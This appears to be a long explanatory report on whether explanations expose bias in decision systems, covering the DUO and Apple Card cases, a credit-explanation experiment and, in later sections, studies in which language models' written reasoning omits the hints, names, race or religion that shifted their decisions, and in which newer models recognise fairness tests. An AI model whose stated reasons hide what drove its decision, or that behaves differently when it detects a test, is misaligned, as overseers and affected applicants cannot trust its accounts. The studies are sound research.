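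The Dutch data protection authority also criticised the criteria. According to DataGuidance, a legal information service, the authority found that they rested on "experience and common sense" without objective justification. Random checks showed a consistent link between distance and misuse, so at least one criterion had some predictive value. The authority's criticism did not depend on group statistics, because a student who received an explanation of her own score could have asked why a vocational course raised it.

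The government has since agreed to compensate former students. DutchNews.nl's *Students who faced discrimination by Duo to get compensation* puts the cost at €80 million, with €500 each for about 12,000 students whom inspectors visited and €2,000 each for 10,000 who lost part of their grants or faced other sanctions.

Cursor's *State Commission* reports that in 2026 a Dutch state commission on discrimination urged the government to stop data-driven profiling and instead check people at random or check everyone. Large random samples would also provide the missing evidence about misuse in each group. DUO is developing a new system, which independent reviewers will assess before it is used.

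### The Apple Card investigation

The Apple Card dispute began in November 2019, when a customer whose credit limit was 20 times his wife's accused Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, of sex discrimination. A co-founder of Apple then reported a similar difference in his own household. Both couples shared finances, so the different limits looked hard to justify.

The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). It reviewed thousands of pages of records, interviewed complainants and obtained data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch in August 2019 until the complaints began. It analysed the data with regression, which can compare men and women while holding other recorded characteristics equal. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes,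 and the Department found no evidence of unlawful disparate treatment or disparate impact.

The Department also asked the bank to explain its decision about every person who had complained. In each case the bank identified factors such as credit score, income, debt or missed payments, and none was an unlawful basis for the decision. The spouses shared their money, but they had separate credit histories and usually different credit scores. Some couples had put only one partner's name on the mortgage, and in others one partner had several credit cards and the other had just one.

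With so many applicants, the regression would probably have detected a harsher standard for women if the bank had applied one widely. It could not rule out a mistake in a particular woman's file, or the possibility that women received lower limits on average because their credit histories were shorter or their recorded incomes lower. As in town 1, comparing only people with equivalent credit records would hide such a gap in average limits.

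The Department's report does not give approval rates or average credit limits for men and women, so readers cannot tell whether there was an overall gap or how large it was. It also does not list the variables in the regression. The applications came from the card's first few months, when there was little evidence yet on whether the bank's model predicted repayment equally well for women and men.

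The New York State Department of Financial Services warned that even lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination, and it did not treat its finding as proof that access to credit was equal. For instance, payday lenders often report unpaid loans to credit agencies but not repaid ones, so borrowers can damage their scores by defaulting but can't improve them by repaying. The Department also noted that most people who complained about the Apple Card had good access to credit elsewhere, so their experiences were weak evidence about applicants who had been shut out.

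In the Dutch case, Algorithm Audit compared groups without adjusting for education, age or distance, because it wanted to know whether those criteria put one group at a disadvantage. In New York, the Department instead asked whether the bank treated people with equivalent credit characteristics alike.

The Department was more critical of how the bank had communicated its decisions. A customer service agent could not tell the first complainant why the limits differed, even though the bank could explain every disputed decision when a regulator asked. The law required the bank to give reasons for refusals but not for low limits. Customers also had to wait six months to appeal. The Department concluded that the bank could have reduced the confusion caused by its lack of transparency.

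Better explanations would have helped individual customers. A woman could have learned that her husband had a higher limit because of his longer credit history, but she still could not have known how the bank treated women in general.

The bank raised the limits of the two women in the original complaints within days and dropped the six-month wait. Apple later described on its website the data used in credit decisions. In June 2020 the companies introduced a programme that gives some rejected applicants step-by-step instructions for qualifying. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had obtained a card. These changes improved the treatment of individual customers, although the investigation had found no unlawful pattern.

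### A lending settlement and a welfare-fraud model

Regulators can also object when a company never looks for a pattern. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, which alleged that Earnest had failed to test its lending models for disparate impact. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes alleged harm to Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants from both the models and manual decisions.

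A single accurate refusal letter would have revealed one of the alleged practices. Orrick's *Massachusetts attorney general settles with student lender for $2.5M* (2025) describes this practice, a "knock-out rule" that automatically refused applicants because of their immigration status.

Another allegation concerned the cohort default rate, which measures how often a college's former students default on their loans. A lender could cite this rate in a refusal letter, but only a comparison of results by race would show whether using it disadvantaged Black applicants. The case ended in a settlement, so it shows what the state considered a failure but does not prove that the models discriminated.

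Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning to flag possible fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25. Its own *UC Advances model fairness assessment* (2025) estimates that fraud and error amounted to between zero and £60 million.

In the assessment, DWP judges whether the model is a reasonable and proportionate way to prevent fraud. It considers the statistical results alongside wider factors, including how quickly claimants receive their money if the model refers their requests for review. DWP can therefore keep the model despite a statistical disparity if it decides that other factors justify doing so.

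In August 2026 the IMA, which monitors the rights of European citizens in Britain, said it was assured that DWP had effective safeguards against unnecessary bias (IMA, 2026). It had discussed the assessment with DWP and drawn on assurances from other organisations. This is weaker evidence than an independent analysis of the claims, such as Algorithm Audit's analysis of DUO's checks.

### What the cases share

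The health-care, DUO and Apple Card investigations depended on information that the people affected did not have. Obermeyer and colleagues had measures of illness separate from the costs the software predicted. Algorithm Audit had national statistics on students' origins, and the New York regulator had the records of hundreds of thousands of other applicants.

All these cases are known because someone conducted an audit or investigation. They show that a disparity can be hidden in individual files, but not how often this happens, because systems that nobody examined are missing from the record. The record also omits faults that a developer noticed in a single explanation and quietly fixed before release, so the published cases may understate how useful explanations are.

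It is also uncertain what people would have done with better explanations. The detailed explanations above are reconstructed from the systems' known inputs, and neither the hospital's patients nor DUO's students received them. Given such explanations, some students might have objected to "vocational education" as a reason for suspicion years before the data protection authority did.

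## Do people who read explanations notice that a system is flawed?

Whether the Dutch students would have objected depends on how people respond to explanations. Researchers have studied this by showing people explanations of faulty decisions. The participants usually caught a wrong fact and often objected when a model openly used race or gender. They were much worse at noticing a poor rule or a proxy, and more explanation sometimes made them even worse at it.

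### A credit experiment in Britain

In February 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British lenders, published *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a randomised experiment with 8,860 UK adults recruited online. Each participant judged five decisions about credit card applications. Participants imagined being the applicant and read a profile that they were to treat as true. They then read a message from the lender giving its decision and an explanation, and chose whether to accept or challenge the decision. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for correct answers.

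Each participant received one of four kinds of explanation, chosen at random:

- **Data only:** all six pieces of information available to the algorithm, with their sources and the averages for past applicants. This explanation did not show which of the six the algorithm had used.
- **Features:** only the information that the algorithm had used, with the importance of each item and whether it helped or hurt the application.
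- **Combined:** the features explanation, plus sources and averages.
- **Combined with rule:** the same again, plus the exact rule behind the decision.

The data-only group was the comparison group. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether explaining a decision is better than not explaining it.

Two of the five decisions, an approval and a refusal, were correct. The other three were mistaken refusals. In one of these, the algorithm had a wrong input. The lender's message listed a debt collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile, so anyone who compared the two could find the mistake.

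In the other two, the inputs were right but the decision logic was flawed. One applicant earned £180,000 and was using only 11 percent of the available credit, but the algorithm relied entirely on a single debt collection account. The algorithm ignored another applicant's £280,000 income and refused them because of a late payment, heavy use of a small credit limit and a low share of credit paid off. To find these errors, participants had to judge for themselves whether the algorithm's reasoning made sense, because checking facts would not reveal them.

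The table gives the results for the data-only group and, for the other groups, the difference in percentage points.

| | Data only | Features | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Accepted the correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Accepted the correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Challenged the wrong input | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
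| Challenged over-reliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the ignored feature | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about disagreeing | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |
| Felt they had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |

Nearly everyone accepted the correct refusal, so participants were not simply objecting to bad news. Two of the fuller explanations helped people slightly when the input was wrong. But all three made people less likely to challenge flawed logic, and the one that gave the exact rule had the largest effect.

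People with the fuller explanations did learn more about the algorithm. The share who could identify its most important factor rose by 16 to 18 points, from 67 percent. But they were less likely to object when the algorithm had done something unreasonable.

They also felt more confident. The survey asked how confident they would feel disagreeing with a decision they thought was wrong, so the answers measure willingness to object more than certainty about having judged correctly. If a lender had chosen an explanation by asking customers whether they had enough information, it would have picked the one with the exact rule, which produced the worst judgements.

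Challenging a decision is also easier than working out what is wrong with it. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports that, among people who challenged the mistaken refusal involving the ignored feature, 61 percent of the data-only group picked the right reason from a list, compared with 44 percent of the group with the rule. Combined with the detection rates, this means that about 31 percent of the whole data-only group both challenged the decision and picked the right reason, compared with about 14 percent of the group with the rule. For the wrong input, the fuller explanations helped, and 78 to 80 percent of challengers picked the right reason, up from 69 percent.

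### Why more explanation may have made people less critical

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that people spot a mistake more easily when they have less to read. In the wrong-input case, the features explanation listed only the debt collection account, while the data-only explanation listed it among six items. If this is the reason for the small improvement, the improvement could disappear or reverse for an algorithm that uses many features.

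The second hypothesis is that explanations of the logic act as confirmatory information, leading people to check whether the algorithm followed its rule instead of whether the rule is any good. The applicant with the £180,000 income had one debt collection account, and the rule was to refuse anyone with such an account. A participant who checked the decision against the rule would have found that the algorithm had applied it correctly.

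The effect of adding the rule supports this idea. The version with the rule was otherwise identical to the combined explanation, but the rule cut detection of over-reliance from 71 to 59 percent and of the ignored feature from 36 to 31 percent.

The larger comparison with the data-only group is harder to interpret. The data-only message showed the £180,000 income beside the average of £43,166, which made the refusal look odd. The other messages left income out because the algorithm had not used it, although participants could still see it in the profile. Some of the drop may therefore have come from removing a useful hint. Belton and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the experiment to show why the explanations had these effects.

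The experiment also used a simplified algorithm, which the researchers built from real credit files to predict missed payments. They treated a decision as correct if it matched their predictions. Real lenders consider other things too, and some might have reasonable doubts about a high earner who had paid late and was using most of a small credit limit. Some participants who accepted the decision to refuse this applicant may therefore have had good reasons. The experiment also included only one case of each error, so the size of the effects may depend on the details of those cases.

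The experiment also did not test whether people can detect group disparities. Participants judged one applicant at a time and learned nothing about, for example, how the algorithm treated men compared with women.

### When a model openly uses race

Other experiments asked people directly about fairness. In an early one, *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019), 160 online workers in the United States saw predictions about whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The model was trained on real records from Florida, and race was one of its inputs. Each participant rated the fairness of six predictions, two of which would have changed if the defendant's race had been different. Dodge and colleagues call this "disparate impact", but it is closer to what lawyers call disparate treatment.

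Some participants received global explanations, such as a list of how heavily the model weighed each feature. Others received local explanations. One type, the counterfactual, explicitly showed when a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction. Another showed what had happened to similar defendants in the past.

Participants rated the predictions that depended on race as less fair, and this difference was larger with local explanations than with global ones. Counterfactuals exposed the problem best, but only to people who already thought using race was unfair. They did not lower the ratings of the participants, about a third, who considered it fair or had no strong view. The evidence that the type of explanation mattered was borderline until the researchers accounted for these prior views.

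People also noticed a difference between whole models. Half of the participants saw predictions from a version trained on data that the researchers had adjusted to reduce racial bias, and on average they rated its predictions as fairer. But every participant received some explanation, so the experiment does not show how much the explanations contributed.

Dodge and colleagues deliberately included cases in which race mattered. They found only 23 in the data, compared with 992 in which race made no difference. Someone who read six explanations at random would have had about a one in eight chance of seeing at least one that revealed the problem.

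### When the bias works through a proxy

Readers of explanations have less to object to when a model does not use race or gender directly. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) compared direct and indirect use of gender in an experiment with 350 Americans. Participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model that was biased against women. The researchers had added invented genders to real loan records so that women in the data were more likely to repay late. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and women's colleges acted as a proxy for gender.

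Each participant first judged five women and five men. The model predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay on time. Some participants also saw a feature attribution, shown as a bar chart.

Participants who saw a chart that included gender rated the model as less fair than those who did not see the chart, but a chart that included university made no significant difference to ratings. One participant suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to tell from the charts whether the model was discriminating. Others took the model's bias as information about the college, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

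Participants who saw explanations approved fewer women, whether the chart included gender or university. Even people who had recognised the bias tended to follow it. Participants' predictions also became more accurate, but the researchers had constructed the data so that women repaid late more often, which meant that following the bias raised measured accuracy. In every condition, people still treated men and women more equally than the model did on its own.

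Goyal and colleagues then told participants that the model had approved 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women overall, which falls short of the four-fifths rule. Some of those who saw universities also received a chart of which colleges were associated with women, while the rest received only a general warning about proxies. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

This helped participants who had explanations and saw universities. They now rated the model less fair, approved more women and treated the two groups more equally, even without the chart of colleges. Where the explanations included gender, participants also approved more women, but the gap between men and women did not narrow significantly.

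Without explanations, the approval rates alone had no significant effect. Adding the chart of colleges led participants to recognise the unfairness, but they did not treat the groups more equally. Goyal and colleagues suggest that these participants knew there was a problem but could not tell which predictions to overturn without explanations.

People who had both explanations and group information recognised the bias more often than people who had neither, but their decisions were not significantly more equal. The group information seems mainly to have undone the harm the explanations caused.

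Ten applicants were also too few to reveal a pattern, since a single applicant accounted for the gap between 60 and 40 percent. Participants who saw universities could not count approvals by gender, which is the same difficulty an analyst has when explanations carry no group labels.

### Acting on a suspicion

Someone who suspects bias still has to decide when to overrule the model. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2022) studied this using a model that predicted people's occupations from short biographies. Some explanations highlighted words associated with gender, and others highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job.

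In Gallaga's University of Texas article, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the model when the explanation highlighted gender. They suspected gender bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. A model can use gender and still get a particular person's occupation right, so readers can't tell from a highlighted gendered word whether that prediction is wrong.

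Explanations that looked relevant to the job instead led people to rely on the model in ways that reinforced errors matching gender stereotypes. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that feature-based explanations are not a reliable way to make outcomes fairer.

Researchers have found similar problems in experiments unrelated to discrimination. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews studies of whether explanations help people follow an AI system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In some studies, people made better decisions with explanations. However, if the system is usually right, people can improve their results just by trusting it more, without getting better at spotting its mistakes. Explanations often failed to help people tell good advice from bad, and in many studies they made the problem worse.

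A biased model's influence may also last. Goyal and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and others in which explanations led participants to make less fair decisions, even after they stopped seeing the model's predictions and explanations.

### Feeling that a decision is fair

Many studies measure whether explanations make people feel that a system is fair, which is different from whether people can tell if it is. The survey by Deck and colleagues separates these questions by sorting the claims it reviews into seven types. The broadest is that explanations promote fairness in some unspecified sense. Three are that explanations help people report statistical unfairness, trace its sources and reduce it. The other three are that explanations inform people's judgements of fairness, improve their perceptions of it, and help them apply their own ideas of what is fair.

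Explanations can make an unfair system seem fairer. Deck and colleagues cite one study in which people's ratings of fairness depended mainly on whether the decision was in their favour. In another study they cite, explanations raised trust and perceived fairness even though the researchers had presented the model as unfair. Deck and colleagues argue that explanations should aim for calibrated perceptions, meaning that people consider a system fair only when it is.

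By that standard, a fall in perceived fairness can be a success. The survey quotes Starke and others' finding that perceived fairness fell when explanations helped people understand "biased distributions". As in Goyal and colleagues' experiment, people became more critical once they understood something about the overall pattern of decisions.

Deck and colleagues also question whether auditors who mainly care about how outcomes differ between groups need explanations, since they can measure those differences directly. They see more promise in using explanations to consider whether a feature is a legitimate basis for a decision, provided that people first settle which uses are acceptable. Dodge and colleagues' participants disagreed over race, which shows why that condition matters. The survey by Deck and colleagues does not cover the FCA experiment because its search for articles ended in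 September 2022.

In all the experiments above, researchers chose the explanations and had no reason to hide a fault. Deck and colleagues describe an experiment by John-Mathews which suggests that companies do have a reason to hide faults, because the explanations least likely to reveal unfair treatment attract the fewest complaints. They also cite a proof by Le Merrer and Trédan that a person who receives a single explanation from a remote system cannot tell whether the provider has falsified it.

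## Do a language model's stated reasons reveal its biases?

The experiments so far explained decisions with charts, lists of features and short rules. A language model's chain of thought can cover anything in an application, including details that nobody recorded as a feature, such as the tone of a cover letter. Since this reasoning can also shape the decision, a reader might expect it to mention an applicant's race if the model took race into account.

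A model's stated reasons may not reveal that an applicant's name affected its decision, because the name can influence the reasoning as well as the answer. A name could make the model slightly more likely to call a gap in someone's experience "a concern" instead of "a minor issue", and the rest of the reasoning could follow from that choice. Every sentence would then be about qualifications, even though the name had changed the decision.

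### Tests with planted hints

Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman demonstrated such omissions in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the team added misleading cues to difficult reasoning questions, such as worked examples whose right answers followed a pattern of position, or a statement attributing an answer to an authority. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but their explanations did not mention the cues.

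Later tests used reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Young reports that in a 2025 study by Chen and others, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25 percent of the hints that had influenced its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39 percent. Young then tested 12 models with downloadable weights and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. In a keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers, so someone who read only the final answers would miss most of them.

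Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation can be incomplete without misrepresenting the reasoning it does describe. They told models that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer and then generated many explanations for each question. For one small model, the chance that at least one explanation mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90 percent within 16 attempts. For two others it stayed below 50 percent, and extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was instead in the question's metadata. They also found that a hint could influence the answer through written reasoning that never mentioned the hint.

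An explanation that leaves out the factor that tipped a decision may be unfaithful or merely incomplete. The difference matters for understanding how models reason, but less for a refused applicant, who will probably read only one explanation and will not learn about the factor from it in either case.

### The same résumé, accepted and rejected

Unlike planted hints, which are artificial, names and pronouns appear on ordinary job applications. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models 111 real IT résumés and changed only the candidates' names and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the models recommended interviews at nearly equal rates for each group.

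Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. Some prompts also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10 percent. Gaps in interview rates now reached 12 percentage points. Every gap favoured Black over White candidates or women over men.

Asking models to reason did not reliably remove the racial gap. When GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only "yes" or "no" to prompts that described Meta's culture, the gap was 6 to 9 points. It disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the prompt also demanded highly selective hiring. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of 18 models on anonymised résumés, likewise found that asking for a rationale reduced bias in some models and increased it in others.

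Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords about race and gender, and also had GPT-4o review it. Neither check found any mention of them in the cases where the decisions were biased. They then looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4 in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. It had made opposite decisions about two versions of the same résumé in 63 cases, and its reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender in any of them.

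One of these résumés listed about 20 years of technical experience, mostly in the military, and a degree in electrical engineering. When the candidate was named Tamika Williams, with the pronouns she/her, the model recommended an interview, writing that the military background showed discipline and that her core skills were transferable. When the candidate was named Todd Baker, with he/him, the model recommended rejection. It noted the same long experience but wrote that a mainly government and military career, without experience at a modern technology company, might not put him in the top tier.

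Both responses also criticised the résumé's format and questioned how well a government background would suit Meta. Either could pass for a recruiter's sensible notes, and someone who read only one would have little reason to suspect that the name mattered. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) found that even logically sound reasoning can accompany a biased answer, after three of its authors examined 257 chains of thought on tests of gender bias.

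Names can also suggest social class, among other things, so the gaps might not be due to race and gender. Karvonen and Marks have some evidence against that explanation. In four open models, they identified patterns of internal activity associated with race and gender and neutralised them while the models ran. The gaps then fell below 2.5 points. The method also reduced the gaps when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college.

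The prompts were simpler than real recruitment, since most lacked a detailed job description. The standard prompt also asked for only one or two sentences of reasoning, which left little room to list every influence. But Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning about Williams and Baker was much longer and mentioned neither race nor gender.

### Why one flipped pair proves little

The two decisions about Williams and Baker are weak evidence of bias on their own, because language models can give different answers to the same input. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) ran two newer models seven times on 572 unchanged CVs, with the models labelling each candidate a fit or not a fit. With GPT-6 Luna, 5.6 percent of the labels differed from that CV's most common label, and with GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.7 percent did. A second run on Todd Baker's résumé might have recommended an interview even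 with the same name.

McNemar's test separates a consistent preference from this kind of noise. It sets aside every pair in which both versions received the same decision. Among the rest, b is the number of pairs in which only the first version succeeded, and c is the number in which only the second did. If the change of name has no effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the flips depart from an even split:

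χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 pairs of résumés that differ only in the name:

| Flips favouring the first name | Flips favouring the second name | Gap in interview rates | χ² | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the name has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 points | 0 | 100% |
| 55 | 45 | 1 point | 0.81 | 37% |
| 70 | 30 | 4 points | 15.21 | About 1 in 10,000 |

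Any single flip favours someone, so one flip cannot show whether the name matters. A split of 70 to 30 is very unlikely to be luck, and because the résumés in each pair were otherwise identical, the auditor can attribute the imbalance to the names. But the auditor cannot tell which of the 70 candidates benefited from their name, because if random flips go equally in both directions, about 30 of those 70 were probably random too.

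*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the test to 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates with distinctively Black or White names. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, made different decisions in 1,396 pairs. Only the White candidate succeeded in 953 of these, and only the Black candidate in 443. The resulting χ² is about 186, far more than chance would plausibly produce. Yet the gap in success rates was only 2.1 percentage points, and the model treated both candidates the same in 94 percent of pairs.

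### A search for unverbalized biases

Karvonen and Marks decided in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a program that also looks for factors nobody has chosen beforehand. It searches for unverbalized biases, which are factors that measurably shift a model's decisions but that the model rarely cites in its written reasoning. The program works as follows:

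1. It groups similar applications and selects 30 of them. A language model reads these and proposes factors that might influence a decision, such as religion or writing style. This model does not see any of the tested model's answers.
2. Another language model writes two versions of each application that differ in one factor. For gender, it might change "he" to "she" and Christopher to Christina. A third model rejects factors whose paired versions also differ in other ways.
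3. The tested model decides on the original applications. If it cites a factor as a reason in more than 30 percent of its responses, the program drops that factor because the model already discloses it.
4. The tested model decides on both versions of each application, starting with about 200 applications and adding more in stages. The program looks at the pairs whose decisions flip, and drops any factor that the model cites in more than 30 percent of them.
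5. The program applies McNemar's test to the remaining factors and reports those with a statistically significant effect.

Repeating a detail from the application does not count as citing it. If a response lists an applicant's religion among the facts but mentions only debt in its reasoning, the program treats religion as uncited.

Testing many factors raises the risk of false alarms. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 100 factors with no effect would produce about five apparently significant results. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the threshold by the number of factors tested, a method called the Bonferroni correction. With 100 factors, a result counts as significant only if it would arise by chance less than 0.05 percent of the time. The threshold is even stricter in the early stages, because they check the results repeatedly and each check could produce a false alarm.

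The study covered seven models and three kinds of decision: 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The loan and university applications were synthetic. These are some of the biases the program found:

| Model and task | Version that succeeded more often | Difference in success rate | How often the model cited the factor when its decision flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
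| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority religion | 3.7 points | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 points | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | Female applicant | 4.3 points | 10.9% |
| QwQ-32B, hiring | Fluent in Spanish | 4.0 points | 11.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, loans | Formal writing | 4.4 points | 2.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, loans | Flawless English | 3.5 points | 1.0% |

The religion test changed a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation and kept the financial details the same. One response called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern, and the other concluded that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it, but neither cited religion. Across all 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants with a minority religious affiliation 3.7 percentage points more often. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points,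 so the direction of the shift is more certain than its size.

The published results imply that roughly 350 of the 2,500 pairs flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. A reader who saw only one pair, and it was among those 130, would have concluded that the model was biased the opposite way.

In the test of ethnicity, a 55-year-old janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income inconsistent with his job, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When the application described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan. Questioning such an income is reasonable, so the first explanation would look careful to anyone who had not seen the second.

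Every gender bias that the program reported favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured the minority group. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination against these groups, but they have no direct evidence for this. The hiring task covered only software engineering, so the results do not show whether the preference for women extends to other occupations.

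Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean a systematic shift in decisions, whether or not the shift is unfair. For example, an employer might have good reason to prefer a Spanish speaker for a job that involves Spanish-speaking customers. Whether a factor is a legitimate basis for a decision depends on the task and requires a separate judgement. The program identifies factors that need this judgement, and its findings do not prove discrimination.

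To check that the program could find hidden biases, the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B secret preferences and told it to leave them out of its reasoning. The program detected 34 of the 40 preferences. When they told the model to state its preferences openly, the program correctly excluded all 40. The program can miss a bias that the first language model does not propose. It also relies on another model to judge whether a response cites a factor, and in a sample of 100 responses, that model's judgements matched people's 84 percent of the time.

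### What the written reasons do reveal

In their written reasoning, models often mention the kinds of factors that an auditor would want to know about. In a breakdown of six models, Arcuschin and colleagues count 1,926 combinations of a model and a proposed factor. The program dropped 1,554 of them, or 81 percent, because the model cited the factor too often. Another 323 showed no significant effect, and the remaining 49 were unverbalized biases. The program dropped many of the cited factors before fully testing their effect, so we can't conclude from these counts that each one changed decisions.

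Large effects sometimes appeared in the models' stated reasons. In one follow-up test, better English raised success in hiring by 21.5 points and appeared in the reasoning in 79 percent of responses. Gemma 3 12B was also more likely to approve loans for applicants with better English, but this appeared in its reasoning in only 1 percent of the cases where the decision flipped. A factor that appears in a model's stated reasons in one task may therefore be missing from them in another.

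Models also differ in how openly they discuss demographic factors. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5 percent of ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. In university admissions, Grok sometimes wrote that an applicant would add diversity, and in loan decisions it noted demographic details but called them irrelevant. The program can count even these disclaimers as citing the factor and drop it, so Grok's short list of unverbalized biases does not mean its decisions were less biased.

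The 30 percent threshold for disclosure is also low. A model that cited religion in 35 percent of flipped cases would count as disclosing it, even though 65 percent of those explanations would leave it out. Someone reading hundreds of them would soon see religion mentioned, but an applicant who received only one probably would not.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the best case for the value of stated reasons. They asked whether an explanation helps an observer to predict what the model will do in a similar case. Other language models played the observer, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible:

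(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 85 percent, they gain 5 of the 20 missing points, which is a score of 25 percent. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, scores ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about how it decides.

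But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that every observer made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men.

Highly misleading explanations did not usually involve protected characteristics. When models predicted people's incomes, explanations were no more likely to be highly misleading if the similar case differed in race, sex or age. They were more likely to be so if it differed in education or occupation. Mayne and colleagues conclude that unfaithful explanations mostly reflected the difficulty of describing complicated judgements, not an attempt to obscure social bias. By contrast, *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) found explanations that hid the influence of social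 bias in a task designed to test for it.

The positive results are compatible with biases that a model doesn't state. If religion changes 4 decisions in every 100, explanations that never mention it can still help an observer predict the other 96. Mayne and colleagues' measure averages over many kinds of change, so a small, consistent preference would barely affect it.

### Newer models

The models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested were no longer the latest by late 2026, and biases can change between generations. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White candidates, whereas the 13 later models they tested either favoured Black candidates, by up to 3 points, or showed no significant racial gap. OpenAI's models went from favouring White candidates in 2023 to slightly favouring Black candidates in 2024 and showing no detectable preference in 2026.

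*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested how five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, judged applicants for jobs, loans and medical care when only the names changed. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Ul Haq and colleagues also found no significant effect of gender, ethnicity or origin on the scores or rankings that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol gave job applicants, though they warn that the models' random variation could hide small biases.

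These results are encouraging, but they concern decisions rather than explanations. Gao and colleagues allowed only one-word answers, and Vohra and Ravikiran disabled reasoning wherever they could. Neither study shows whether a newer model that had a bias would mention it in its written reasoning.

Newer models may also detect the tests. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models several identical applications under different names and later asked what the request had been for. The models identified a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time without prompting. They also ranked identical candidates equally, so those comparisons could not reveal a preference. When the researchers disguised the test by varying the candidates' qualifications, the models identified it as a fairness test without prompting only 2 percent of the time. These rankings are therefore more informative, and they showed no significant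 racial gap either.

The direction of a bias can also depend on the question. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five older models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked for salary estimates. Every model's average estimate was 1 to 2.8 percent higher for the male versions, although several studies of interview decisions had found a preference for women.

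The models also wrote a short recommendation for each version. On average, recommendations for women used more adjectives about warmth and fewer about agency, such as decisiveness. Most of this difference came from descriptions that the researchers had put in the résumés, and names and pronouns alone rarely had a significant effect. A single recommendation that calls a woman warm is unremarkable, so the difference became visible only when Keita and colleagues compared thousands of recommendations.

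## Can many local explanations be added up to reveal a disparity?

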